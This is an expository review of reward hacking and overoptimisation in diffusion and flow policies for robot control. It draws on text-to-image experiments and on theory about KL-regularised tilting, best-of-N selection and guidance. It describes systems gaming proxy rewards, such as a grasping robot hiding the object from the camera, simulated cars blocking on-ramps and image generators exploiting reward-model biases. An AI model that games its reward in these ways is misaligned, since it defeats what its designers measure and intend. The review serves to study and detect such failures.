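# Reward hacking and overoptimisation in diffusion policies for control

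## Diffusion models as controllers and the meaning of overoptimisation

Diffusion models are neural networks that generate data by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. They are best known for generating images from text, but since about 2022 roboticists have also used them widely to generate movement (Wolf, Liu and colleagues, *Diffusion Models for Robotic Manipulation*, 2025). A controller of this kind is called a diffusion policy, where a policy is a rule that turns what a robot observes into what it does next.

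Engineers usually train a diffusion policy first to imitate demonstrations, which produces the reference policy, and then train it further to increase its reward. They can rarely compute the true reward, which measures what they actually want, so they optimise a proxy reward instead. Overoptimisation and reward hacking are the common terms for the failure in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the robot gets worse at its task.

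### From noise to an action chunk

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that most later work builds on. Its policy takes the last few camera observations and generates an action chunk, a list of numbers representing a short sequence of future actions. The robot executes part of the chunk, then takes new observations and generates another. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses chunks of 50 consecutive motor commands at up to 50 commands a second, so one chunk can cover a second of movement.

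The policy in *π0* uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion with a simpler training rule. Take a demonstrated chunk a₁ and a random vector a₀ of the same size. Pick a number t between 0 and 1 and mix the two: aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + t·a₁. The network v receives the mixture, the number t and the current observations s, and it must output the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss as an average over random draws of all these quantities:

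L = E ‖ v(aₜ, t, s) − (a₁ − a₀) ‖²

To act, the robot's computer draws a fresh random vector a, sets t to 0, and repeats one sampling step until t reaches 1:

a ← a + δ · v(a, t, s),  t ← t + δ

Black and colleagues take ten such steps, with δ = 0.1.

Squared error makes the network's best output an average over all demonstrations that could have produced a given mixture. When the mixture is nearly pure noise, that average points toward the middle of the data. As t grows, fewer demonstrations fit and the chunk converges to one of them. This matters when a task has several good solutions. In one test by Chi and colleagues, the robot can go round a block on the left or right, and it would hit the block if it followed an average of the two routes. Their policy starts from different noise on each run and produces a route round one side. With too few sampling steps, the output is again an average,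 and Wolf and colleagues warn that flow matching can then produce infeasible movements.

In the original diffusion method, the network predicts the noise in a chunk, and each step subtracts some of it and adds a little fresh noise. For the purposes of reward, diffusion and flow are interchangeable. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* that an exact linear formula converts a flow network's velocity into the gradient of the log-probability of an action, which is what a diffusion network learns.

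### Rewards, critics and fixed datasets

Suppose an arm has to pick a cup off a table and place it on a tray. The state s is what the controller has to go on at one moment, here the camera images and the joint angles. A reward is a number attached to each step. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, who trained a robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, use a rule that would suit the cup as well: −1 for every step, 0 for the last step if the attempt succeeds, and a large negative number if it fails. The return is the sum of the rewards until the attempt ends. An arm that delivers the cup after 120 steps earns −120, and one that drops it earns much less. (Many authors also shrink later rewards by a discount factor.)

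If the policy needs 100 more steps on average from the arm's current state, the value V(s) of that state is −100. If a particular grasp would lead to delivery in 80 steps, its value Q(s,a) is −80. The advantage of that grasp is A = Q − V = +20.

Nobody knows Q exactly, so a network called a critic estimates it from recorded attempts. The usual training rule moves the estimate of Q(s,a) toward the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next state, so an error in a later estimate can spread to earlier ones. Amin and colleagues avoid this by fitting their value function directly to the returns of finished attempts. They call this less optimal in principle, but simple and reliable.

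In offline reinforcement learning, the policy has to improve from a fixed dataset, without making new attempts. Zhou and colleagues explain that offline methods keep the policy near the data because it can otherwise exploit the critic's overestimates for out-of-distribution actions, which real experience never corrects. For example, suppose the dataset holds only slow, careful grasps and the critic overrates a fast snatch at the cup's rim. A live robot could try the snatch, and a few dropped cups would correct the estimate, but in offline training the error remains.

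### The shared target and the ways of pushing toward it

Most of the methods aim, exactly or approximately, at the same compromise: maximise the expected Q minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWRL*, organise the whole field around the solution to this problem (they write λ for β):

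π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/β)

The formula shifts the reference policy toward actions to which the critic assigns high values. β has the same units as Q, and if one action's Q-value is β higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e, about 2.7. A large β leaves the reference policy nearly unchanged. As β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the actions with the highest Q-values among those the reference policy can produce. Replacing Q with the advantage gives the same policy, because V(s) is the same for every action and cancels.

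The critic's estimate can be written as the true Q plus an error, so the exponential tilt multiplies each action's probability by both exp(Q/β) and exp(error/β). Lowering β therefore amplifies the error as much as the true value.

The choice of reference policy also matters. Gao and colleagues distinguish methods that keep the learned policy near the one that generated the dataset from methods that keep it near its own previous checkpoint. In the second group, the tilts from successive rounds multiply, so with an unchanged critic, ten rounds at a given β are equivalent to one round at β/10.

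Gradient guidance changes the sampling step without changing the trained policy. It adds (1/β)·∇Q to v so that each step also moves in the direction that increases the critic's value. The method comes from classifier guidance in image generation, and 1/β is the guidance weight. An ordinary critic is trained only on clean action chunks, but most of the sampling passes through noisy ones. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) describes two ways to handle this: training a critic that also takes the noise level as input, which takes more compute, or taking the gradient at an estimate of the clean action. Zhou and colleagues use the second approach and estimate the clean action by following v in a single jump to t = 1.

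Classifier-free guidance needs no critic gradient. Frans and colleagues train one network both with and without a label that marks an action's advantage as non-negative, then sample by blending its outputs v as (1 − w)·v(no label) + w·v(label). At w = 1 the policy imitates the better actions, and above 1 it extrapolates past them. Amin and colleagues say that high weights can push actions to the extremes of their range and make the robot aggressive, so they mostly use a stricter criterion for the label instead.

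In best-of-N, the policy samples N chunks and the robot executes the one the critic scores highest. The reference policy could have produced any executed chunk by itself, even if that chunk was unlikely.

Reward-weighted training uses the imitation loss but multiplies each example's loss by a weight such as exp(Q/β). It uses the critic's values but not its gradients. In the offline case, the network also learns to copy only recorded actions. Amin and colleagues object that the weighting effectively discards much of the data.

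In training through critic gradients, the policy generates an action chunk, the critic scores it, and the gradient is backpropagated through the sampling steps into the policy's weights. Backpropagating through every step takes a lot of compute and can be unstable, so some methods use a one-step estimate or distil the policy into a one-step network. The critic's score doesn't keep the policy near the data, so these methods usually add an imitation loss.

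Policy-gradient reinforcement learning runs the policy, usually in a simulator, and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. A diffusion policy has no tractable formula for that probability. DPPO, one of the methods Gao and colleagues cover, avoids this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision with a Gaussian probability.

### Overoptimisation and reward hacking

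"Overoptimisation" as a measured quantity comes from work on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised a policy against them. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true score (the large model's) first rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, define overoptimisation as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. Like many authors, they also use "reward hacking" as a synonym, although the formal work on reward hacking defines that term differently.

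*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Being unhackable is a very strict condition. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards meet it only if they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. The definition therefore covers what could go wrong with a proxy, and almost every proxy is hackable under it.

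Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a more usable version with two conditions. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits, which rules out rewards that were never sensible. And the policy optimised for the proxy must end up with less true reward than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Here R is the true reward and J is the expected return. One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is the negative of total commute time, which rise together under ordinary driving. Optimising speed led the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely but the cars on the ramps never arrived. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to about −57,000.

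The curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted for best-of-N shows how much the two definitions differ. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and that policy's true reward is set to zero, the true reward is d(c₁ − c₂d), where c₁ and c₂ are fitted constants. It peaks at d = c₁/(2c₂) and returns to zero at d = c₁/c₂. Any policy past the peak is overoptimised, but between these two points it is still better than the starting policy. Reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense begins only once the true reward drops below zero, at four times the KL divergence of the peak if the fit holds that far.

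In everyday use, reward hacking means that a policy earns a high proxy reward without doing what the designer intended. An arm that hides the tray from the camera, and so triggers a faulty success detector, has hacked its reward. An arm that hurries its grasps until more cups slip has overoptimised for speed, but few people would call that a hack, because the arm is still carrying out the intended task of delivering cups. Researchers can show overoptimisation by measuring true reward at several levels of optimisation pressure, but to identify a hack, someone has to look at what the robot does.

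Two other patterns can be mistaken for reward hacking or overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that if the proxy is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, selecting hard on the proxy yields less true reward than it predicts, but the true reward still rises. A gap between proxy and true reward is therefore not overoptimisation by itself. A drop in performance under strong guidance is not always overoptimisation either. Zhou and colleagues built a one-dimensional example in which Q is exactly right, but guidance with the gradient taken at noisy actions still led to the wrong action at every guidance weight they tried. The error comes from the sampler, so a better critic would not help.

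### The proxies that control uses

An image reward model is a network trained on human choices between pictures to score a finished picture against a prompt. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that such models are accurate only near their training data. Rule-based rewards, such as checking whether a text-recognition program can read the words in the picture, each measure a single attribute. Both kinds of reward have counterparts in control.

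A simulator reward is a hand-written formula over the simulated state. The formula isn't learned from data, so its value is exact in any state the policy reaches. Problems come from what the formula leaves out or from the simulator itself. Skalse and colleagues cite a cartwheeling gait in Half-Cheetah, a standard running task, that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

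The critic has no close counterpart in an image reward model. It scores an action by what will follow from it, so the correct score changes whenever the policy changes. The critic can also be wrong when the reward is right. For example, it may overrate the fast snatch even if every success label in the cup dataset is accurate. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore distinguish offline reinforcement learning, where the problem is a lack of coverage in the data, from their own setting, where the reward function is misspecified. More data can fix the lack of coverage but not the misspecified reward.

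In control, a learned reward model scores whether a robot is succeeding, often from camera images. It is the closest equivalent to the reward models that score generated images, except that the robot can change the scene being scored. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot trained to grasp an object that placed itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model wrongly scored this as a success.

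A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what follows an action, and the policy's reward is calculated from those predictions. If the model predicts that a gripper keeps hold of a cup it would really have dropped, even a correct reward formula gives the wrong total. Errors also compound, because each predicted step builds on the one before. Laidlaw and colleagues note that methods of this type commonly restrict how far the policy may stray, because learned models may not generalise beyond their data. Image generation has no equivalent of this compounding error, because a picture is finished once the model has generated it.

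Control has an advantage over image generation because people can often check the outcome directly, such as whether a cup is on a tray, while the true reward for a picture is a matter of taste. Amin and colleagues counted successful completions per hour, with human raters judging whether each attempt succeeded.

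## What overoptimisation looks like in text-to-image models

Developers tune text-to-image models much as roboticists tune a diffusion policy. They start with a generator that imitates a large collection of captioned pictures, generate images for a list of prompts, score the images with a proxy reward, and adjust the generator so later images score higher. The prompt corresponds to the robot's state and the image to the action chunk.

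Three kinds of proxy reward are common. Aesthetic predictors estimate how attractive a picture would look to people. Human-preference models include PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS series. Prompt-consistency rewards check whether the image contains what the prompt describes, using an object detector, a text-recognition program or a network that compares pictures with captions. Many recent experiments optimise these rewards with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that generates a group of images for each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

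### What each kind of reward produces

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trains the same generator on four different rewards and tracks eight scores during training. The rewards are HPS, an object detector called Grounding DINO, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt (ORM), and HPS combined with the detector. The generator, Janus-Pro, produces an image as a sequence of tokens and is not a diffusion model, so the experiment is better evidence about the rewards than about diffusion.

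Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score but lowered the detector and ORM scores. The pictures took on vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours. The HPS run's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of about 3,000. Training on the detector or on ORM steadily raised the score used as the reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and a general image-quality score. These models produced simple scenes built around the requested object, with less variety and realism. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours stayed over-saturated.

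Other preference models have their own biases. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li et al., 2025) reports that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. *NormGuard* (2026) adds over-sharpening and unnatural lighting. These biases can also override the prompt. In an example from *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), HPSv3 scored a colour image above a black-and-white one even though the prompt specified black and white.

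Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *DiT-Reward* that the artefact depends on more than the preference data. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large against two reward models that had learned from the same mixture of human choices. One, HPSv3, was built on a vision-language model, and the other on the image generator itself. Both runs ended in rigid, front-facing subjects and invented detail, but HPSv3 increased saturation and contrast, while the other reward model led to muted colours and unrequested faces.

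The clearest examples for aesthetic rewards come from *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the names of 45 animals and compared training methods at the same aesthetic score of about 7. AlignProp, which backpropagates the reward's gradient into the generator, gave the animals one fixed painting style. DDPO, a policy-gradient method, produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish".

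He and colleagues report the largest measured losses from prompt-consistency rewards. They trained a flow model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using GRPO with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. When they rewarded GenEval, which checks the number, colour and position of objects, it rose from 0.63 to 0.95 in 2,000 steps, while HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73. In a second run, they rewarded legible text. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93 in 600 steps, but HPSv3 fell to 8.11 and GenEval, which measures a different kind of prompt consistency, fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

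Training on one reward can raise it substantially before other measures of quality begin to fall. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator only on CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. After 200 steps, the CLIP score was up 3.4%, and two human-preference scores had fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3%, and the preference scores were down 2.8% and 4.4%. CLIP was the least accurate of the four scoring models that the paper compared with human choices. It matched the human choice on 60% of image pairs, while the best model matched it on 88%.

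Hong and colleagues found one kind of failure under all four of their rewards: broken structure, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing an artefact, and counted how often existing reward models scored the clean image higher. HPS did so in 108 pairs, which is close to chance, and the aesthetic predictor in only 84. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. If a reward model can't detect an extra arm, training has no reason to remove it. (Their own remedy is an additional reward that penalises artefacts.)

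But visible artefacts don't always mean the model has become worse overall. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the images on a separate benchmark. After training on HPS, the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro improved on every rating, with realism rising from 0.36 to 0.45. The 7-billion-parameter version started from a much higher level, and its realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 while its aesthetic rating rose from 0.55 to 0.65. The smaller model probably improved on every rating because a weak generator has so much to gain that even a flawed reward helps. Training the larger model on ORM improved all three ratings, and training it on the detector barely changed its overall score.

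### Scoring a tuned model on other rewards

Image researchers have no counterpart to the large reward model that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used as the true reward. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed a substitute they call cross-reward generalisation, in which they tune the generator on one reward model and score its images with another. They plot the held-out score against the training reward. If the held-out score levels off or falls as the training reward rises, they treat this as a sign of overoptimisation.

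Plotting results against the training reward instead of the number of training steps makes comparisons between methods fairer. At any given step, a method that learns slowly seems to avoid overoptimisation because it has not yet raised the reward much. Conversely, when Zhang and colleagues raised DDPO's update frequency from 2 to 100 per epoch, the reward rose faster and overoptimisation got worse.

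They used the procedure to support their own training method, TDPO. In DDPO every denoising step receives the score of the finished image. TDPO trains a critic to predict that score from the partly denoised image xₜ, and rewards each step by the difference:

reward at step t = R(x₀) − R̂(xₜ)

Here R(x₀) is the score of the finished image and R̂(xₜ) is the critic's prediction. A second version, TDPO-R, also resets the critic's active neurons every ten epochs, on the theory that these neurons overfit early experience. Resetting the dormant neurons instead made overoptimisation worse. At equal training reward, both versions had better held-out scores than DDPO and AlignProp, including on eight animals that were not in the training prompts.

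That ranking has not held up well. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods until each reached an aesthetic score of about 6.0, then compared them on twelve other measures. Of the seven, TDPO produced the least diverse images and those furthest from the reference set. Its ImageReward score was 0.68, down from 0.92 for the untuned model, but its PickScore had barely changed (21.31 against 21.29). A researcher who had held out only PickScore would have seen no problem. Yan and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which came first or second on all twelve measures, so their ranking needs independent confirmation as much as the earlier one did, although comparing methods at a matched training score is sound whichever method wins.

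More seriously, several held-out reward models can be wrong together. Shen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev, a flow model, on HPS with existing methods and asked trained annotators to rate images for 500 prompts. The last column gives the percentage of images rated excellent overall.

| Training method | HPS (trained on) | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward | Excellent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
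| None | 0.289 | 5.867 | 22.671 | 1.115 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.903 | 22.975 | 1.195 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 5.729 | 22.932 | 1.178 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 6.022 | 22.803 | 1.218 | 3.7% |

With ReFL and DanceGRPO, scores from all four reward models rose, but people rated fewer images excellent. The share rated excellent for realism also fell, from 8.2% to 5.5% with ReFL and 5.3% with DanceGRPO, though these percentages are small. Unlike the reward scores, the GenEval score fell with DanceGRPO, from 0.678 to 0.585, perhaps because GenEval counts objects and so doesn't share the preference models' biases. A held-out measure is more useful when it works differently from the proxy.

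Even human judgement is an unreliable standard for images, because annotators often disagree. Shen and colleagues cite agreement rates of 65.7% and 59.7% on two widely used preference datasets. Yang and colleagues instead used GPT-5 and Gemini as outside judges, scoring images for 2,048 prompts every 60 training steps. The training reward climbed from −0.94 to 5.06 and kept rising after both judges' scores had peaked. Artefacts were visible by about step 1,020, despite a KL penalty. Short runs can end before overoptimisation appears. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a proxy reward and a held-out PickScore rose together over 150 steps, but longer optimisation led to unrequested objects and drift in style.

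### Whether reward gradients are to blame

ReFL and DRaFT, like AlignProp, use the gradient of the reward model, which tells the training exactly which change to each pixel would raise the score. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that both methods produce over-detailed images with high-frequency noise, and argues that direct access to the gradient makes them more prone to reward hacking than policy-gradient training. Shen and colleagues put more weight on timing. To keep backpropagation manageable, these methods usually tune only the last denoising steps, which determine texture and colour. (A third explanation blames sharp peaks in the reward function, and its proponents respond by flattening them.)

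Reward gradients may lead to overoptimisation sooner, but they can't be the whole explanation, because other methods overoptimise too. DanceGRPO doesn't use the reward gradient, yet annotators rated its images below those of DRaFT. The large losses that He and colleagues measured also came from policy-gradient training. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* uses an even lighter intervention, training a policy to choose the sampler's settings. For most settings, training on HPSv3 raised the win rate when HPSv3 was the judge and lowered it when Gemini was.

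### Four tests for a controller

The image experiments suggest four tests that make sense for a diffusion policy as well:

- Held-out test: the proxy reward rises while a measure that the training did not use falls.
- Departure test: the outputs move away from the training data.
- Diversity test: the outputs for the same input become more alike.
- Recurrence test: the same high-scoring artefact appears again and again.

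The held-out test is the easiest to apply to control and the most informative. If the proxy is a critic, the researcher can raise the optimisation pressure in stages and count successful attempts at each stage, which leaves less room for disagreement than rating pictures. The test is harder when the training reward is task success itself, because the researcher then needs another measure, such as the force of the grasp or success in a room the robot has not seen. Small samples are also a problem. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time has a standard error of about 9 percentage points over 20 trials, so a researcher who runs 20 trials on a physical robot can't distinguish a small decline from chance.

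The departure test is possible in control but harder to interpret. Image researchers compare two sets of pictures using FID, which measures how far apart the sets are in the average and spread of their features. Yan and colleagues measured FIDs from 49 to 101 at almost the same aesthetic score, so methods with similar proxy rewards can differ widely in how far they have moved. A robot's actions need to be compared with those recorded in similar states, and a dataset may hold only one or two of these. A model can also improve by moving away from its starting point. In one experiment by He and colleagues, the untuned model drew exactly ten objects on request 1% of the time, and GRPO raised this to 28% although the training prompts stopped at nine. In control, a large departure is mainly a sign that the critic's estimates may be unreliable for the new actions.

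Diversity is harder still, partly because it can fail separately from quality. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes semantic collapse, where the content becomes unrecognisable, from diversity collapse, which it measures by the average perceptual distance between pairs of images. He and colleagues' GenEval run is a clear case of diversity collapse, with their diversity score falling from 21.8 to 15.6. But B2Diff, one of the methods Yan and colleagues tested, reached the same aesthetic score as the others with no loss of diversity by one common measure. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) reports diversity both across all images and among images for the same prompt. The second figure corresponds to a robot's choices in a single state, whereas actions across states vary simply because the situations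 differ.

Robotics papers rarely report action diversity, and there is no agreed target for it. Someone who asks for four pictures of a dog usually wants four different dogs, but a robot that has to get round a block needs only one route that works. Always going left is sensible if left is faster, though it becomes a weakness if something later blocks that side. The untuned model's diversity isn't a safe target either. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that even for images, keeping a tuned model close to the base model gives a worse trade-off between reward and diversity than necessary, because the base model can be the wrong reference. A fall in action diversity is therefore evidence of overoptimisation only if success or robustness falls with it.

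The recurrence test relies on a person noticing the flaw. A third arm is obvious in a picture, but a faulty grasp may show only in a slowed-down recording. A motion may also recur simply because it is the best one, so researchers need to check whether the critic gives high scores to attempts that fail in the same way. Averages can hide such cases, which is why Ba and colleagues also count the share of individual images that score worse than the baseline on every reward. The paired check by Hong and colleagues would transfer well to robots. A researcher could collect successful and failed attempts from similar starting states and count how often the critic ranks the success higher. This needs no further training, and a result near 50% would show that the critic can't reliably tell success from failure before any policy had exploited that weakness.

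## What theory predicts for control

A little algebra shows how true reward should change as a method optimises a proxy more strongly, and why this change should differ between methods. An example in which an action is a single number illustrates most of the algebra.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot arm reaches for a cup, and a is how much faster than usual it moves. The reference policy draws a from the normal distribution N(0,1). The proxy reward is a, so a faster reach always scores higher. The true reward is a − a²/4, which is highest at a = 2 and, past a = 4, is lower than at the usual speed. Over actions from the reference policy, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.94, so a designer who checked the proxy against the data would be satisfied with it.

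Now tilt the policy by exp(wa), where w is 1/β. Because −a²/2 + wa equals −(a − w)²/2 plus a constant, the tilted policy is N(w,1), the same bell curve moved w to the right. The mean of a² is then w² + 1, which gives:

mean true reward = w − (w² + 1)/4

KL divergence = w²/2

| w | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
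| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.25 | 8 |

The gain over the reference policy is d(√2 − d/2), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This has the same form as the best-of-N curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted. They chose that form from data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then used it to predict a run up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The curve can arise in any domain, not only language, if the proxy is nearly right where data are plentiful and its error grows faster than the benefit.

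In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, for best-of-N and tilting, true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as optimisation pressure increases. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise to a single peak and then fall, or fall and then rise. So overoptimisation isn't inevitable, although the theorem's title suggests it is.

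The theorem is also stated too broadly, because it doesn't hold for every bounded, non-negative true reward. Let u be an action's rank under the proxy, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If the true reward is 1 + cos(log(−log u)), the best-of-N curve keeps rising and falling as N grows. The curve does turn only once when the true reward has a single peak as the proxy score increases, as it does for the arm. A robot's success rate averages over many states, whose peaks may be at different proxy scores, so researchers can't infer the curve from two levels of optimisation pressure and need to test several.

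### Reward-weighted training runs out of data

Suppose the designer has 1,000 recorded actions from the same reference policy and weights each by exp(wa). The target is again N(w,1), but the trained policy can only copy recorded actions, and the highest of 1,000 draws is usually near 3.2. With a very large w, the policy copies that one action, which has an average true reward of about 0.6, whereas under the exact tilt the average true reward can keep falling as w grows.

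Weighting the samples adds noise, which is usually measured by the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For n samples from this policy it is about n·exp(−w²), or 368 of the 1,000 at w = 1 and 18 at w = 2. At w = 3 the formula gives less than one, so it no longer applies, and a few top-scoring samples have nearly all the weight. Each extra nat of KL divergence divides the effective sample size by about 7.

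Staying within the data helps only if the data don't contain the actions that the proxy overrates. A larger dataset reduces the noise but weakens this protection, because it is more likely to contain such actions. For example, the highest of a million draws is near 4.9, where the true reward is about −1.1.

### Best-of-N, for one chunk and for an episode

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that best-of-N moves a policy by at most

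log N − (N − 1)/N

nats from the reference. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. It is exact in the worked example, where no two samples tie, but it can be far too high elsewhere. If a policy has only two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes. A critic that gives the same score to many chunks would have a similar effect.

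| N | Bound (nats) | Mean true reward in the worked example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.58 |

True reward peaks near N = 32 and falls back to −0.25 at roughly 50,000 samples. The peak is higher than the tilt's 0.75 because selection narrows the distribution of actions as well as shifting it, and a wider spread lowers the average true reward when the true reward curves downward. The example predicts a gain for the small N that is practical on a robot.

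But a robot selects again at every chunk. Beirami and colleagues study the equivalent case in language, where a model repeatedly picks the best of N blocks of text and continues from it. They prove that the bound on divergence for the whole sequence is the single-block bound multiplied by the number of blocks. The same bound holds for a robot, because its surroundings respond to a given action in the same way under either policy and so add nothing to the divergence. An episode of 50 chunks at N = 4 can therefore diverge from the reference by up to 32 nats. A robot that chose among complete episodes would need more than 10¹⁴ of them to diverge as far.

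These 32 nats aren't comparable with the 8 nats that cancelled the gain in the worked example, because they are spread over 50 mild choices. But with a total this large, there is no assurance that the robot will behave much as before. By Pinsker's inequality, if two policies are K nats apart, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(K/2). For one chunk at N = 4, this limit is 0.56. By the fourth chunk it is above 1, so it no longer restricts how much the probabilities can differ.

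Nats also measure a policy's change relative to its own spread. Best-of-16 shifts the arm by a millimetre or two when the sampled chunks differ by a millimetre, but the same 1.84 nats can replace one grasp with another when the samples include both.

### Changed actions lead to changed states

A text-to-image model receives its prompt once, and tuning doesn't change which prompts it gets. A robot's actions, however, affect what it observes next. Suppose best-of-N sampling favours fast reaches, and the gripper sometimes knocks a cup as a result. The next camera image shows a tilted cup, which appears in no demonstration, so the policy and the critic both have to extrapolate, even if the next action chunk is an ordinary one.

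According to Frans and colleagues, a new policy is at least as good as the old one if the advantage of its actions averages zero or more over the states it visits. Practical algorithms instead average over the states in the data, which come from the old policy. This is a reasonable approximation only while the two policies stay close.

Frans and colleagues also prove that if the advantage is exact, the tilted policy improves on the reference at any guidance weight. Its actions are then better on average in every state, so the result holds whichever states the robot reaches. When the advantage is estimated, errors in unfamiliar states fully affect the policy's performance, but an average over recorded states will not reveal them.

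Small risks then build up over an episode. If each chunk has a 2% chance of leading to a state from which the robot can't recover, about 64% of 50-chunk episodes will fail. But the robot also observes the scene again before each chunk, so it can correct a poor start. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. A robot that wipes a table can repeat a missed stroke, but one that has pushed a cup onto the floor has failed.

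### Why guidance misses the exact tilt

So far the tilt has been exact. To sample it, a diffusion policy needs the right gradient at every noise level, which Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derived. For a partly denoised action aₜ, the score to follow is

Qₜ(s, aₜ) = log E[ exp(Q(s,a)/β) | aₜ ]

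where the average covers all the clean actions a that could lie behind aₜ. An ordinary critic, trained only on clean actions, doesn't supply this quantity. Lu and colleagues show that earlier guided samplers used substitutes that don't guarantee the tilted distribution.

The worked example shows how large the error can be. Suppose each flow-matching step adds w, the slope of the proxy, to the velocity, as if the noisy action were already clean. This correction stays constant, whereas the exact one fades to zero as the noise disappears. With many small steps, the result is N(1.25w, 1) instead of N(w, 1). A designer who sets w = 4 expects a true reward of −0.25 and gets about −1.5.

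Taking the gradient through an estimate of the clean action gives the right distribution here because the proxy is linear and the policy has a single peak. If the policy can take either of two routes around an obstacle, the estimate early in denoising averages them, so the critic scores a path through the obstacle that the policy would never take.

Better approximations exist. Lu and colleagues train a network to predict Qₜ by comparing the scores of several sampled actions, and prove that it converges to the exact guidance with unlimited data and model capacity. Gao and colleagues describe online methods that sample several possible clean actions and average their critic gradients, giving more weight to actions with higher scores. These methods correct the sampler, not the critic's errors. True reward in the first table still falls after w = 2, even though the table assumes a perfect sampler.

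Classifier-free guidance avoids the noisy critic but has a different target. Frans and colleagues label each action as either qualifying or not, so in theory the guidance weight should make no difference. They found that changing the weight could still improve performance, so the effect must come from how the sampler approximates the target.

*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) analyses policies that take a requested advantage y as an input. Under a Gaussian assumption, guidance with weight w multiplies the reference policy by exp(−w(y − A)²/2σ²), where A is the action's advantage and σ sets how widely the labels scatter around it. This favours actions whose advantage is close to y and penalises any that exceed it. If the arm's proxy serves as the advantage, raising w moves the action closer to y but never past it. The true reward then approaches its maximum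 of 1 when y is 2, but approaches −3 when y is 6.

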